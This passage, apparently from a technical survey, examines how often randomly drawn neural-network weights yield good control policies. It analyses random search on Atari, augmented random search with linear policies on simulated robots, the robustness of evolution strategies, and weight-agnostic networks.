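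Such and colleagues therefore tested the policy on 200 new episodes, each beginning with up to 30 steps in which the player does nothing. The median score was 3,170, with a 95% confidence interval from 2,580 to 3,170. They concluded that it generalizes to other starting conditions.

This test is weaker than it looks, because the emulator is deterministic. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) explain in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* that in almost all games, the same actions from the same start always lead to the same outcome. The idle steps change only the starting position. If there are 0 to 30 idle steps, there are at most 31 different starts, so a network that always chooses the same action for the same screens can play at most 31 different episodes. The 200 episodes must then have included many exact repeats, which would also explain why the upper end of the confidence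 interval equals the median.

Machado and colleagues tested an algorithm called the Brute to show how far an agent can get without reacting to the screen. It records the action sequences it has tried, follows the best one so far, and occasionally makes a random change. In the deterministic emulator, it averaged 6,909 points on Asterix, compared with 3,501 for DQN, when both were given 50 million frames.

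They then switched on "sticky actions", which gave the emulator a 25% chance at every step of repeating the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. The Brute's average on Asterix fell to 308, while DQN's was 3,123. On Seaquest the Brute's average fell from 621 to 81, while DQN's hardly changed. According to Machado and colleagues, methods like the Brute still perform well when random idle steps at the start are used instead.

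Evolved networks can have the same weakness. Machado and colleagues reproduce results from Hausknecht and Stone (2015), who evolved networks for 61 Atari games. Networks evolved without randomness scored much worse when the games included mild noise. Those evolved with random disturbances scored lower in the deterministic games but were more robust to noise.

A random network does not store a sequence of actions, and the Frostbite policy's success on a second, harder level suggests that it used the screen to some extent. But choosing the best of 100,000 networks in a deterministic game favours those whose mistakes happen to do no harm. Such and colleagues did not use sticky actions, which would have exposed these networks. Their hit rates could therefore overstate how many networks would still play well when the timing varies.

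### Weak baselines and later agents

The comparison with A3C is the least reliable of the three. A3C's published scores came from episodes that began at positions taken from human play, while episodes for the other methods began with idle steps, as in their training. Some of the gap on the six games may therefore come from A3C's harder or unfamiliar starts.

DQN was already an old baseline in 2017. Such and colleagues deliberately used the original version instead of improved ones because their genetic algorithm was also basic. Later agents scored much higher. MEME, the agent presented in *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022), scored far above random search on all 13 games with the same budget of 1 billion frames. On Frostbite it averaged 526,240, and 498,640 in a separate experiment with sticky actions. MEME's episodes could last 108,000 frames, which gave it more time to collect points,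 but this alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

To put the random search scores in perspective, the next table combines results from Such and colleagues and *Human-level Atari 200x faster* with the human and random-action baselines listed in *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020).

| Game | Random actions | Random search | DQN | Human | MEME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
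| Skiing | −17,098 | −7,679 | −13,062 | −4,337 | −3,273 |
| Venture | 0 | 488 | 163 | 1,188 | 2,860 |
| Zaxxon | 33 | 2,538 | 5,363 | 9,173 | 77,942 |
| Seaquest | 68 | 503 | 5,861 | 42,055 | 960,181 |

On a scale where random actions score 0% and the human baseline 100%, random search reached 74% on Skiing, 41% on Venture, 27% on Zaxxon and 1% on Seaquest. "High-quality" fairly describes the Skiing result and perhaps the Venture result, but not the other two. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues caution that the human baseline may understate what people can achieve.

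An agent can also be easy to outscore early in its training. Agent57 was the first deep reinforcement learning agent to exceed the human baseline on all 57 standard Atari games, with a training budget that could reach 90 billion frames or more. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* reports that after 1 billion frames it scored 980 on Frostbite, −25,261 on Skiing and 478 on Venture. All three scores are below those of random search, although the difference on Venture is far smaller than the variation between runs. These are also the three games on which random search outscored DQN.

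Skiing and Venture are hard for gradient-based agents. In Skiing, the player must pass through a series of gates as fast as possible. Each missed gate adds a five-second penalty, but the reward comes only at the end, so a learning agent has to work out which of its many earlier actions caused the penalty. Random search avoids this problem because it compares total scores without assigning credit to single actions.

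Very simple behaviour may also be enough to score well on Skiing. A skier who heads straight down will miss gates but finish quickly, and may beat one who wanders across the slope. A network that nearly always chooses the same action could do this, and networks like that are probably common under μ. The obvious check would be the score of a constant policy, which Such and colleagues do not report.

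Venture is hard because finding any reward can take hundreds of actions. Many agents explore by occasionally taking a random action, and these actions tend to cancel out, such as a step left and then a step right. A random network keeps the same weights for the whole episode, so its actions are consistent over time. Such and colleagues call this temporally extended exploration, a term from earlier work, and suggest it may explain why searching over weights did well.

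They give two arguments for it. A network always acts the same way in the same state, which makes it easier to tell from its score whether that behavior is good. It also tends to act similarly in many states, for example by always going up, which can carry it further than a series of unrelated moves.

The scores on Venture fit this account. Choosing actions at random earns 0 on average, while the best random network scored 488 and at least one in several thousand scored above 163. The comparison is imperfect because it sets an average against the best of many draws, but it illustrates that drawing weights at random is very different from drawing actions at random. Random weights seem to make persistent behaviour much more likely than independent random actions do.

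MuZero, another strong agent, learns some of these games far better than others. In Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues' table, it scores almost 1 million points on Seaquest but −29,968 on Skiing and 0.4 on Venture. A guess that outscores a trained agent on one of these games may therefore be better evidence about how the agent learns than about how common good policies are.

### Why benchmarks can be easy

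Such and colleagues suggest that many Atari games are easier than the low scores of leading algorithms imply. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) give one way to measure a game's difficulty in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*. For each state and action, they compute the expected return from taking that action and then acting uniformly at random until the end of the episode. A greedy policy takes the action with the highest expected return in each state.

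They computed these values exactly for 155 deterministic tasks: 67 from Atari games, 55 levels from the Procgen benchmark and 33 small grid worlds. In 104 of the tasks, the greedy policy was optimal. PPO, a popular gradient-based algorithm, found an optimal policy in 80 of those 104, but in only 15 of the other 51.

The effective horizon extends this idea to tasks where the greedy policy fails. Suppose that an algorithm tries every possible sequence of the next k actions, finishes each with m random playouts, and averages the returns. It commits to the first action of the best sequence, then repeats the procedure at the next step. With A actions and T steps per episode, the whole process takes

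T² · A^k · m = T² · A^(k + log_A m)

steps in total. The effective horizon H is the smallest value of k + log_A m that gives the algorithm at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy. If T is 50, A is 3 and H is 5, for instance, the algorithm needs about 600,000 steps.

Laidlaw and colleagues show that H is at most 10.2 for the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway. In the worst case, a task of that size would take about 10²⁵ steps to solve, but PPO and DQN both solved this one in under 1.5 million. Among the 155 tasks, for those PPO solved, estimates based on H had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the number of steps PPO needed, compared with 0.69 for the best earlier measure tested.

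A task can have a short effective horizon and still have a low hit rate. In one of their examples, every optimal action earns a reward of 1 and every other action earns nothing. The effective horizon H is small because the value of each action is easy to estimate separately. But with three actions and 50 steps, a random guess at the whole sequence has only about a 1 in 7 × 10²³ chance of earning the full reward. H measures how easily a search can build a policy step by step, so it helps explain why training succeeds, and perhaps why the genetic algorithm does, but not why blind draws of the weights sometimes work.

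It may, however, help explain Skiing. If all the rewards in the same example arrive at the end of the episode, H stays the same, because random playouts continue to the end and still collect them. So delayed reward alone doesn't necessarily make a task hard for methods that compare total scores, even if it makes learning hard for DQN.

The exact results come from shortened tasks of 10 to 200 steps, far less than a full Atari game. Laidlaw and colleagues also ran their step-by-step algorithm on deterministic versions of seven full-length games. It beat both PPO and DQN on two games and one of them on three more. The original measure covers only deterministic tasks and does not account for generalization between similar states, which is unavoidable in a policy network. A follow-up, *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023), extends it to tasks with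 randomness.

### A maze and a walking robot

Such and colleagues tried two further tasks, and success did not come early on either. In the first, a small wheeled robot had to cross a maze, guided by a network of over 4 million weights that received an overhead picture of the maze. The reward rose as the robot's straight-line distance to the goal fell, which led it into dead ends. With the genetic algorithm, the robot got stuck in one of them.

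Each run began with 20,000 random networks. The algorithm would have kept any network that reached the goal, because it would have had the best reward in the population. Such and colleagues did ten runs per method. Their account implies that none reached the goal, which would mean that about 200,000 random networks included no solution. By the rule of three, the hit rate would then be below about 1 in 67,000.

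Such and colleagues did find solutions with this architecture by using novelty search, which ignores the reward and selects networks that end up where few others have been. Random search therefore failed on the maze because solutions were rare under μ, whereas the genetic algorithm failed because the reward led it the wrong way.

The second task was to make a simulated humanoid robot walk. The network received 376 numbers describing the robot's state and set the torques of 17 joints. It had about 167,000 weights, about 1/25 as many as the Atari network. The genetic algorithm used a population of 12,500 networks and averaged each network's score over five episodes.

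On the humanoid task, the genetic algorithm took about 1,500 generations, or nearly 19 million networks, to pass a score of 6,000, which earlier work had counted as solving the task. Evolution strategies needed only about 100 generations. Such and colleagues found this surprising because the genetic algorithm had been fast on Atari and genetic algorithms had previously done well on robots. They report no random-search score for the humanoid, so its hit rate is unknown, but the slow progress from 12,500 random starting points does not suggest that good walkers were common. Having fewer weights evidently did not make this task easy for the genetic algorithm.

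## Adaptive random search and linear policies for simulated robots

The genetic algorithm of Such and colleagues tested nearly 19 million networks before its humanoid robot walked well, with a score of 6,000. A few months later, in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) reached the same score in an average of 142,600 episodes, with a policy that had no hidden layers. Their search is adaptive, with each step starting from the weights that the previous step reached, so its success doesn't show that good walking policies are common enough to guess.

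Mania and colleagues used six tasks from OpenAI Gym that run in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. In each, a simulated body (Swimmer, Hopper, HalfCheetah, Walker2d, Ant or Humanoid) earns reward mainly for moving forward. The linear policy multiplies the vector of observations by a matrix of weights to get the torque at each joint. The humanoid has 376 observations and 17 torques, so its policy has 376 × 17 = 6,392 weights.

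### One step of the search

All weights start at zero, so at first the robot applies no torque at all. The search then repeats three operations:

1. Draw N random directions δ₁, …, δ_N. Each is a full set of weights with independent standard normal entries.
2. For each direction, run one episode with the weights θ + νδ and one with θ − νδ, where ν is a small fixed number.
3. Multiply each direction by the difference between its two returns, average the results, and move θ by α times that average.

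In symbols, with r for the return of one episode,

θ_new = θ + (α/N) · Σ [ r(θ + νδ_k) − r(θ − νδ_k) ] δ_k.

The weights move along a direction if its plus side scored higher, and the opposite way if its minus side scored higher. Directions with a larger difference in score contribute more to the update.

Mania and colleagues call this basic random search and note that it is at least 50 years old. In *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning*, Recht (2018) traces it to Rastrigin, whose main example was an inverted pendulum, a task much like CartPole. At least four research communities have since invented it independently, which helps explain its many names.

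Mania and colleagues added three features and called the result augmented random search (ARS).

The first is reward scaling, which divides each step by the standard deviation of the returns used to compute it. As the humanoid gets better at walking, a small change in its weights can make it fall early, so the returns vary more. Without scaling, the steps at iteration 300 would be a thousand times as large as those at the start.

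The second is state normalization, in which the policy subtracts a running mean from each observation and divides the result by a running standard deviation. Otherwise, changing the weight on an observation that ranges from 90 to 100 would affect the torques far more than an equal change to the weight on one that ranges from −1 to 1. Normalization has almost the same effect as using smaller perturbations for the weights on observations that vary a lot, so it changes the distribution of perturbations that the search draws from.

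The third feature discards the less promising directions. The search ranks each direction by the better of its two returns and uses only the top b.

### The gradient behind the random steps

Although the directions are random, the steps on average follow a gradient. Let J(θ) be the expected return, and define the smoothed return as

J_ν(θ) = E[ J(θ + νδ) ], with δ standard normal.

This is the average return of a cloud of policies centred on θ. Moving the centre makes some policies in the cloud more probable and others less. For the policy at θ + νδ, the logarithm of the probability density changes at the rate δ/ν, which gives

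∇J_ν(θ) = E[ J(θ + νδ) δ ] / ν.

Since δ and −δ are equally probable, this equals

∇J_ν(θ) = E[ (J(θ + νδ) − J(θ − νδ)) δ ] / (2ν).

Each step of basic random search averages N samples of the quantity inside the brackets, so the expected step is 2αν times the gradient of the smoothed return. The search uses only the returns and never differentiates the policy or the simulator.

Testing directions in pairs also cancels any constant added to the returns. Recht points out that with single evaluations, subtracting a million from every reward can make the search a million times slower, even though the ranking of the policies stays the same.

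Smoothing can create a usable gradient where the return itself is flat. Suppose a policy has one weight w and earns 1 if w is positive and 0 otherwise. The return is flat on both sides of zero, so its gradient there is zero. The smoothed return is the probability that w + νδ is positive. At w = −1 and ν = 1, this probability is 16%, and it rises as w increases, so the search can move w toward positive values. At the same w with ν = 0.1, it is less than 1 in 10²³, so in practice every sampled return would be 0 and the search would have no signal to follow.

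In this example, the smoothed return is the hit rate of a normal distribution centred on w. This rate rises as the search moves w, so a high hit rate at the end of a run is partly a result of the search.

Evolution strategies follow the same gradient. *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017) describes the smoothed return as a "Gaussian-blurred version" of the original. Its method also tests perturbations in opposite pairs, but replaces the returns with their ranks, uses a more elaborate rule for step size, and trains neural networks instead of linear policies.

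The search makes progress only if some perturbations score better than others, and this depends on the architecture. Salimans and colleagues used the DQN architecture, which Such and colleagues also searched at random, and found that on some Atari games the perturbed networks tended to take one particular action whatever the screen showed. This supports the suspicion that near-constant policies are common among random networks and helped random search on Skiing. Salimans and colleagues got more varied behaviour by adding virtual batch normalization, which rescales the activity inside the network using a fixed set of reference inputs. With this change, the same random weights produced policies that reacted more to small changes in the image.

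Oller and colleagues call adaptive methods "randomized search" and describe them as "zeroth order cousins" of stochastic gradient descent. Zeroth-order methods use a function's values but not its derivatives.

### Results on six robots

The table gives the average number of episodes each method needed to reach a set score. The first ARS column shows the version with only reward scaling, the second adds normalization, and the third also allows the search to drop directions. The table also includes two gradient-based methods for comparison, natural policy gradient with a linear policy and Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO) with a neural network.

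| Task | Score | ARS, scaling only | ARS, normalized | ARS, top directions | Natural gradient, linear | TRPO, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 325 | 100 | 427 | 427 | 1,450 | not reached |
| Hopper | 3,120 | 89,493 | 3,013 | 1,973 | 13,920 | 10,000 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,430 | 10,240 | 2,720 | 1,707 | 11,250 | 4,250 |
| Walker2d | 4,390 | 392,000 | 89,600 | 24,000 | 36,840 | 14,250 |
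| Ant | 3,580 | 101,066 | 60,533 | 20,800 | 39,240 | 73,500 |
| Humanoid | 6,000 | not reached | 142,600 | 142,600 | about 130,000 | unknown |

On Swimmer, the search tested one direction per step, which took two episodes, so 100 episodes gave only 50 steps. On Humanoid, it tested 230 directions per step and took 310 steps. Mania and colleagues could not train a linear policy for the humanoid without normalization. Dropping directions did not improve results on this task, and the best setting kept all 230.

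These counts understate how many episodes ARS needs because they exclude tuning. For each task, Mania and colleagues tried a grid of settings on three random seeds and reported the setting that needed the fewest episodes. They criticize this practice themselves and ask whether a fair count should include the episodes used for every setting tried.

They then ran the chosen settings on 100 new seeds. About 70% of the runs succeeded on five of the tasks, but only about 20% did on Walker2d. If each run has a 20% chance of success, three runs will all succeed less than 1% of the time. The Walker2d grid had up to 192 combinations of settings, so the table's figure of 24,000 episodes is probably partly due to luck, if both experiments counted success in the same way.

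Some of the successful humanoids hopped on one leg, walked backwards or moved in a swirling motion, mostly on seeds where training was slow. Salimans and colleagues had also seen humanoids walk sideways and backwards after training with evolution strategies, but never with TRPO.

Mania and colleagues also had to change the reward used in training. The Humanoid task gives a survival bonus of 5 points for every time step until the robot falls, so a robot that stands still for 1,000 steps scores nearly 5,000. Hopper, Walker2d and Ant have similar bonuses. With these bonuses, ARS tended to find policies that made the robot stand still, and most small changes to such a policy presumably make the robot fall and lose points. Mania and colleagues therefore subtracted the bonus during training and restored it for the final test. They also consider 5,280, a threshold from earlier work, too low to show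 meaningful walking, since a humanoid that stands still and then falls forward at the end can score above 5,000.

ARS had mixed results against the best gradient-based methods of 2018. After 10 million time steps on HalfCheetah, ARS averaged 5,024 and Soft Actor-Critic, then a new algorithm, averaged about 11,500. After 1 million steps on Walker2d, ARS averaged 894 and PPO about 3,500. ARS did better than both algorithms on Hopper. "State-of-the-art" in the 2018 paper refers to the algorithms of that time.

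### Why linear policies were enough

The idea of using linear policies came from Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*. They trained linear policies with the natural policy gradient on the same six tasks. These policies scored almost as high as neural networks trained with TRPO on Humanoid (6,440 against 6,482) and Hopper (3,651 against 3,668), but lower on HalfCheetah (4,149 against 4,800).

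They also tried policies with a fixed lower layer of random weights, followed by sine units and a trained linear layer. These policies outscored the earlier neural-network results on five of the six tasks. The random layer only had to supply a rich enough set of features for the trained layer to combine.

Simple policies may succeed here partly because the tasks require little. Episodes start from a narrow range of positions and, on several tasks, end when the robot falls, so a policy needs to work only near one repeating cycle of movement. Rajeswaran and colleagues found that their trained walker fell after a small push and could not get up. The swimmer could not turn back after they changed its heading.

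Rajeswaran and colleagues then built harder versions in which, for example, the walker sometimes starts on the ground. A linear policy still learned to get up and move forward, but its gait was less efficient than a neural network's or that of a policy with 500 random features. *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2018) argues that relying on linear policies is unrealistic for tasks with highly complex dynamics. The harder walker results partly support this objection, although Rajeswaran and colleagues still saw no compelling case for multi-layer networks on these benchmarks.

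Recht, one of the inventors of ARS, was also sceptical of the benchmarks. His impression was that they are more about "taking advantage of simulation approximations in MuJoCo" than about learning reasonable ways to walk. The odd gaits are consistent with this but don't prove it, because a real robot could also hop on one leg. Running the trained policies in a different simulator would test his claim more directly. If Recht is right, some of the policies that reach a score of 6,000 would not make a real robot walk, so even an exact hit rate for that score would overstate how common good walking policies are.

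### A small ball on a long slope

How rare could good humanoid policies be if a search can find one in 142,600 episodes? They could be extremely rare. Suppose that the search region is a ball of radius R in a space of d weights, and that the good policies fill a smaller ball inside it, of radius R/10. Volume grows as the d-th power of the radius, so the hit rate of a uniform draw is

p = (1/10)^d = 10^(−d).

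For d = 6,392, this is a rarity of about 21,200 bits, compared with roughly 14 to 18 bits for the best random networks on Atari. Blind search with 142,600 draws would average at least one hit only if the policy had five weights or fewer.

Now give the adaptive search a smooth slope. Let c be the centre of the good ball and let the return be J(θ) = −½|θ − c|², so that it rises steadily towards c. Write e = c − θ for the remaining error. For this return, the difference within a pair of episodes, divided by 2ν, is exactly e · δ. A step with one direction and step size a therefore moves θ by a(e · δ)δ, and on average it multiplies the squared distance to c by

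1 − 2a + a²(d + 2).

The best step size is a = 1/(d + 2), which gives a factor of 1 − 1/(d + 2) per step. A search that starts at distance R from c must reduce the squared distance by a factor of 100 to enter the good ball. This takes about (d + 2) · ln 100, or 4.6(d + 2), steps. At two episodes per step, the search uses about 9.2(d + 2) episodes.

| Weights d | Average blind draws to first hit | Adaptive episodes |
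|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 37 |
| 8 | 100 million | 92 |
| 6,392 | 10^6,392 | 59,000 |

The last figure is of the same order of magnitude as the 142,600 episodes that ARS needed on Humanoid. The agreement is partly coincidence, since real returns are noisy and the real slope is less regular. But it illustrates that a search of this length is compatible with an extremely small hit rate.

Shrinking the good ball to a radius of R/100 doubles the rarity to about 42,500 bits, while the adaptive search needs only twice as many episodes, about 118,000. If the ball keeps its original size but the return is zero outside it, the hit rate stays at 10^(−d), and the adaptive search fails because all its paired differences are zero. The number of episodes an adaptive search needs depends mostly on the slope of the return and very little on the volume of the good ball.

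The experiments on real tasks support the same conclusion. Mania and colleagues removed the survival bonus only in training, so the policies that score 6,000 on the standard test still made up the same share of weight space. The change altered only the slope of the training reward, and the search no longer settled on standing still. On Humanoid, the search failed without normalization and succeeded with it, mainly because normalization reshaped the perturbations.

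The hit rate can be far higher than 10^(−d) because good policies need not fill a ball. For the eight-weight CartPole network, the ball formula gives one hit in 100 million draws, but over 3% of draws solve the task. The scale of the network's weights has no effect, so its good policies form an unbounded cone.

Many weights may also have little or no effect. If good performance requires five of the 6,392 weights to each fall in a particular tenth of their range, and the others can take any value, the hit rate is 1 in 100,000. ARS ignores any observation that hardly varies, so the weights attached to it do not matter. The variety of gaits also suggests that the good humanoid policies lie in several regions instead of one.

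The number of steps adaptive search needs does not depend only on the number of weights. In theory, it is proportional to the number of weights for general non-smooth problems, but Salimans and colleagues argue that it depends on the problem's intrinsic dimension. In their example, a linear model that receives every input twice has twice as many weights, but the problem is no harder, and evolution strategies behave identically once the noise and step size are adjusted. Salimans and colleagues also got slightly better results on Atari with a larger network than with a smaller one.

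The success of ARS shows that linear policies are sufficient for these tasks, and it is evidence that local search can find good ones by improving reward step by step. Mania and colleagues report no blind search, so the fraction of randomly sampled linear policies that would control the humanoid well is unknown.

### Selection for robust regions

Adaptive search does have one link to the volume of good policies. Evolution strategies maximize the average return of a cloud of perturbed policies, so they favour regions of parameter space where most neighbouring policies are also good. *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (Lehman, Chen and colleagues, 2017) demonstrated this first on artificial landscapes with two parameters.

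In one landscape, the return rises along a path that steadily narrows. Evolution strategies with a wide cloud stopped partway, because further on too much of the cloud would have fallen off the path, but they went further with a narrow cloud. In another landscape, shaped like a donut, a wide cloud settled with its centre in the hole, where the return is lowest, because returns on the surrounding ring were so high. The average return over the cloud can thus be high even when the policy at its centre is poor.

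Lehman and colleagues then compared humanoid policies from three methods: evolution strategies, TRPO and the genetic algorithm of Such and colleagues. All the policies used the same network with about 167,000 weights, and all scored about 6,000. Evolution strategies had used 1 million episodes to get there, and the genetic algorithm about 62.5 million. (The linear policy had about 1/26 as many weights as this network, but ARS needed about a seventh as many episodes as evolution strategies.)

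They took ten policies per method and made 1,000 randomly perturbed copies of each, adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every weight, as evolution strategies had done in training. They averaged each copy's return over 100 episodes. The robustness score was the copies' median return divided by the original's return. A score of 0.8, for example, would mean that half of the copies kept at least 80% of the original return, which is a local hit rate of 50% around the trained policy.

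Policies from evolution strategies were significantly more robust than those from the other two methods. The genetic algorithm's policies were less robust even when Lehman and colleagues tested them with the much smaller noise used in their training (standard deviation 0.00224). Training it with larger mutations had failed because too few mutants matched or improved on their parent's performance. Equally good policies can therefore differ greatly in how much of the parameter space around them also contains good policies.

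In 167,000 dimensions, small differences in width become very large differences in volume. A good region that is nine times as wide as another in every dimension has about 10^159,000 times the volume, but it could still be a negligible share of the whole space.

TRPO's policies were more robust than the genetic algorithm's, even though TRPO never perturbs the weights at random. Wide regions of good policies may be easier for a search to find, but the experiment does not test this, and Lehman and colleagues leave the cause to future work.

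*Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (2020) proves that, as the number of perturbations grows, the steps of evolution strategies approach those of a method that measures each return relative to the return at the centre. Both methods use perturbations of the same size, so both follow the smoothed return. Despite the paper's title, this doesn't contradict Lehman and colleagues, who contrast evolution strategies with finite differences that use tiny perturbations. Finite differences of that kind follow the return at a single point and have no built-in preference for wide regions.

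This preference makes policies from evolution strategies a biased sample of good policies. A search that samples a wide cloud of parameters will miss a narrow region, even if that region contains excellent policies. A high density of good policies around a solution found this way is therefore partly a result of the selection. The same caution applies to the later use of evolution strategies on language models.

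## Networks that work with one random weight shared by all connections

Evolution strategies tend to find weights that tolerate small random changes. Gaier and Ha (2019), in *Weight Agnostic Neural Networks*, looked for networks that tolerate far larger changes. Some animals can swim or flee from predators soon after hatching, and Gaier and Ha wanted networks that would likewise be competent before their weights were trained. Their networks work with a random weight, but only if every connection shares it.

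Sharing one weight keeps the amount of computation in the search manageable. Judging a wiring by its score under independent random weights takes many draws. If 1% of weight vectors work for some wiring, six draws will all miss 94% of the time, making that wiring indistinguishable from a useless one. With a single shared weight w, six values roughly cover the range.

### Searching over wirings

The search is a genetic algorithm that changes the wiring and never trains the weights.

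1. The first generation consists of minimal networks. They have no hidden units, and only some of the inputs connect to the outputs.
2. Every network plays several episodes. All its connections carry the same weight, which takes the values −2, −1, −0.5, 0.5, 1 and 2 in turn.
3. The algorithm ranks the networks on two criteria at a time. In 80% of cases these are the mean score over the six weights and the number of connections, where fewer is better. In the other 20% they are the mean score and the score at the best single weight.
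4. High-ranking networks, picked partly at random, become parents, and the algorithm makes altered copies of them. An alteration inserts a hidden unit into an existing connection, adds a new connection, or gives a hidden unit a different activation function.

The activation function turns a unit's total input into its output. The search can choose from ten, including ReLU, tanh, sine, a bell-shaped Gaussian and an inverter that flips the sign. Counting connections keeps the networks small, but some useful structures raise the score only after several additions. The search ignores size in 20% of cases so that these structures can develop.

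Gaier and Ha tested the method on three control tasks. In CartPoleSwingUp, a cart must swing up a hanging pole and balance it without leaving the track, which no linear policy can do. In BipedalWalker, a two-legged robot crosses uneven ground. In CarRacing, a car follows a random track seen from above. A separately trained network compresses each image of the track to 16 numbers, so only the controller is untrained.

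### Scores under four weight conditions

The next table compares the best evolved networks, which have 52, 210 and 245 connections, with fixed architectures that have 71, 2,804 and 867 weights. The fixed architectures are either standard ones or taken from earlier work. Random weights come from a uniform distribution between −2 and 2. Each score is an average over 100 trials, and the ± figures are presumably standard deviations.

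| Task and network | Independent random weights | Random shared weight | Best shared weight | Individually tuned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swing-up, evolved | 57 ± 121 | 515 ± 58 | 723 ± 16 | 932 ± 6 |
| Swing-up, fixed | 21 ± 43 | 7 ± 2 | 8 ± 1 | 918 ± 7 |
| Biped, evolved | −46 ± 54 | 51 ± 108 | 261 ± 58 | 332 ± 1 |
| Biped, fixed | −129 ± 28 | −107 ± 12 | −35 ± 23 | 347 ± 1 |
| Car racing, evolved | −69 ± 31 | 375 ± 177 | 608 ± 161 | 893 ± 74 |
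| Car racing, fixed | −82 ± 13 | −85 ± 27 | −37 ± 36 | 906 ± 21 |

On the swing-up task, the evolved network averaged 515 when all connections shared one random weight, but only 57 when each connection had its own random weight. Tuning the weights individually raised its score to 932 and the fixed network's to 918, so the evolved wiring had almost no advantage after training.

The fixed networks were unlikely to do well with a shared weight. When all the weights in a fully connected layer are equal, every unit in that layer receives the same input, so the network's output can depend only on the sum of the observations. Such a policy cannot treat the cart's position differently from the pole's speed. In the fairer comparison, with independent weights, the evolved networks still did better on all three tasks, but by much less, and both kinds of network did badly on swing-up and car racing.

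Average scores put limits on hit rates. On swing-up, the evolved network averaged 57 with independent random weights, so if no score can be negative, at most 19% of those draws reached a threshold of 300. With a shared weight, it averaged 515 overall and no more than 723 at any value of w, so at least 51% of the values between −2 and 2 must average 300 or more. Both limits ignore sampling error.

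### How the swing-up controller works

The swing-up network is small enough for Gaier and Ha to explain. Let x be the cart's position, with 0 at the centre of the track. By generation 32 the network had three inverters that received x and pushed the cart back towards the centre. Suppose that an inverter connects only to this input and to the output. Its signal passes through two connections, so it adds

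−(w · x) · w = −w²x

to the force. This points towards the centre whether w is positive or negative. With two independent weights the term becomes −w₁w₂x, which pushes the cart towards the edge in half of all draws. Gaier and Ha likewise attribute the failures with independent weights mainly to inconsistent signs.

A Gaussian unit that receives the pole's angular velocity starts the swing. While the pole hangs still, this unit outputs its maximum of 1, and the cart moves towards one edge. As the cart nears the edge, the inverters push back harder and slow it down, which makes the pole swing. The Gaussian unit's output drops as the pole speeds up, so the inverters' push outweighs it and drives the cart quickly back towards the centre, which throws the pole upwards. If the pole falls again, the cycle repeats.

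The Gaussian function has the same value for positive and negative inputs. If the unit connects directly to the output, the sign of w changes only the direction of the first push, and the pole can swing up from either side. By generation 128, the search had added structure that keeps the pole balanced. Balancing is less reliable across weights than the swing-up, but the cycle gives the controller repeated chances to balance the pole.

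If weights are drawn independently from a distribution symmetric around zero and the output unit is linear or tanh, no wiring can have a hit rate above 50% on this task. Reversing the sign of every weight that leads into the output reverses the force at every step. The original and reversed networks are equally likely to be drawn, and if one keeps the cart near the centre, the other drives it off the track. A shared weight avoids this limit because changing its sign also changes the signs of all the earlier connections.

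### A line in 52 dimensions

The best swing-up network has 52 connections, so its parameter space has 52 dimensions. The shared-weight settings (w, w, …, w) form a line through the origin. This line has zero volume, so independent draws from a continuous distribution land on it with probability zero. The score of 515 is therefore an average over settings that blind random search would never sample.

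Other attempts described in Gaier and Ha's appendix suggest that selection made the networks robust mainly to the kind of variation used in the tests. When the search set all the weights to one fixed value, such as 0.7, it was faster and reached a higher final score, but the resulting network failed completely at 0.6. When the search used six values, the networks worked across a range of weights, and some of the best weights were not among the six.

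The researchers first tried independent random weights, with little success. At one point the networks managed to balance poles and make walkers walk, but only because a bug had given every connection the same random value. They arrived at the shared-weight method while trying to understand that result. The failure does not rule out a wiring that works with independent weights, since a search that tries only a few sets of weights per network would have trouble recognizing one.

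They also added Gaussian noise during the search, so that the weights varied around the shared value. In limited tests on swing-up, this made no large difference except at very high noise levels, where the networks performed poorly. The good settings can therefore fill a tube around the line, which does have volume, but the tube may still be a minute part of the space. Suppose that a network works whenever its n weights all fit into some interval that covers a share r of the sampling range. For independent uniform draws, the probability of this is

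p = n · r^(n−1) − (n − 1) · r^n.

If 52 weights are drawn independently and uniformly between −2 and 2, the chance that they all fall within some interval of length 1 is about 1 in 10²⁹. For an interval of length 2, half the full range, the chance is still only about 1 in 10¹⁴.

There are probably good settings outside the tube as well. The largest of a set of non-negative scores is at least the mean of their squares divided by their mean. For scores of 57 ± 121, this lower bound is about 314, so if the ± figure is a standard deviation, at least one of the 100 independent draws scored more than 300. If the tube were the only good region and as narrow as in these examples, all 100 draws would almost certainly have missed it.

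### From selecting weights to selecting wirings

The swing-up search ran 192 networks per generation for 1,024 generations, or 196,608 networks in all. Testing each with six weights took at least about 1.2 million episodes. Gaier and Ha ran the search nine times and picked the best final network for the table. Together, the nine runs evaluated nearly 1.8 million wirings, some of them probably repeats. The chosen network's weights had not been trained before it was tested with random shared weights, but it had been through about as much selection as a trained network.

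We do not know how rare such wirings are, because Gaier and Ha did not sample wirings at random, though they describe the earliest generations as essentially random exploration. The example they show from generation 8, after about 1,500 candidates, performed poorly with nearly all weights, which suggests good wirings are not common among small random ones.

*Neuroevolution Arena* (2026), a later study of evolved networks, describes the result as evidence that topology alone can encode useful biases, although the search also chose the activation functions. Gaier and Ha suspect that the variety of these functions was key, and the controller above relies heavily on its inverters and Gaussian unit.

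The experiment is good evidence that architecture can greatly change the prior over policies. Adding bias units had already changed the hit rates of small controllers, and a search that could redesign the whole network changed them much more. The experiment does not show that good policies are common in ordinary networks, since the fixed swing-up network scored only 21 on average with independent random weights.

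The method also worked for classifying handwritten digits, where guessing gives 10% accuracy. An evolved network with 1,849 connections averaged 82% accuracy with a random shared weight. It reached 91.9% with the best shared weight, about the same as a linear classifier with thousands of trained weights.

### Choosing connections in a random network

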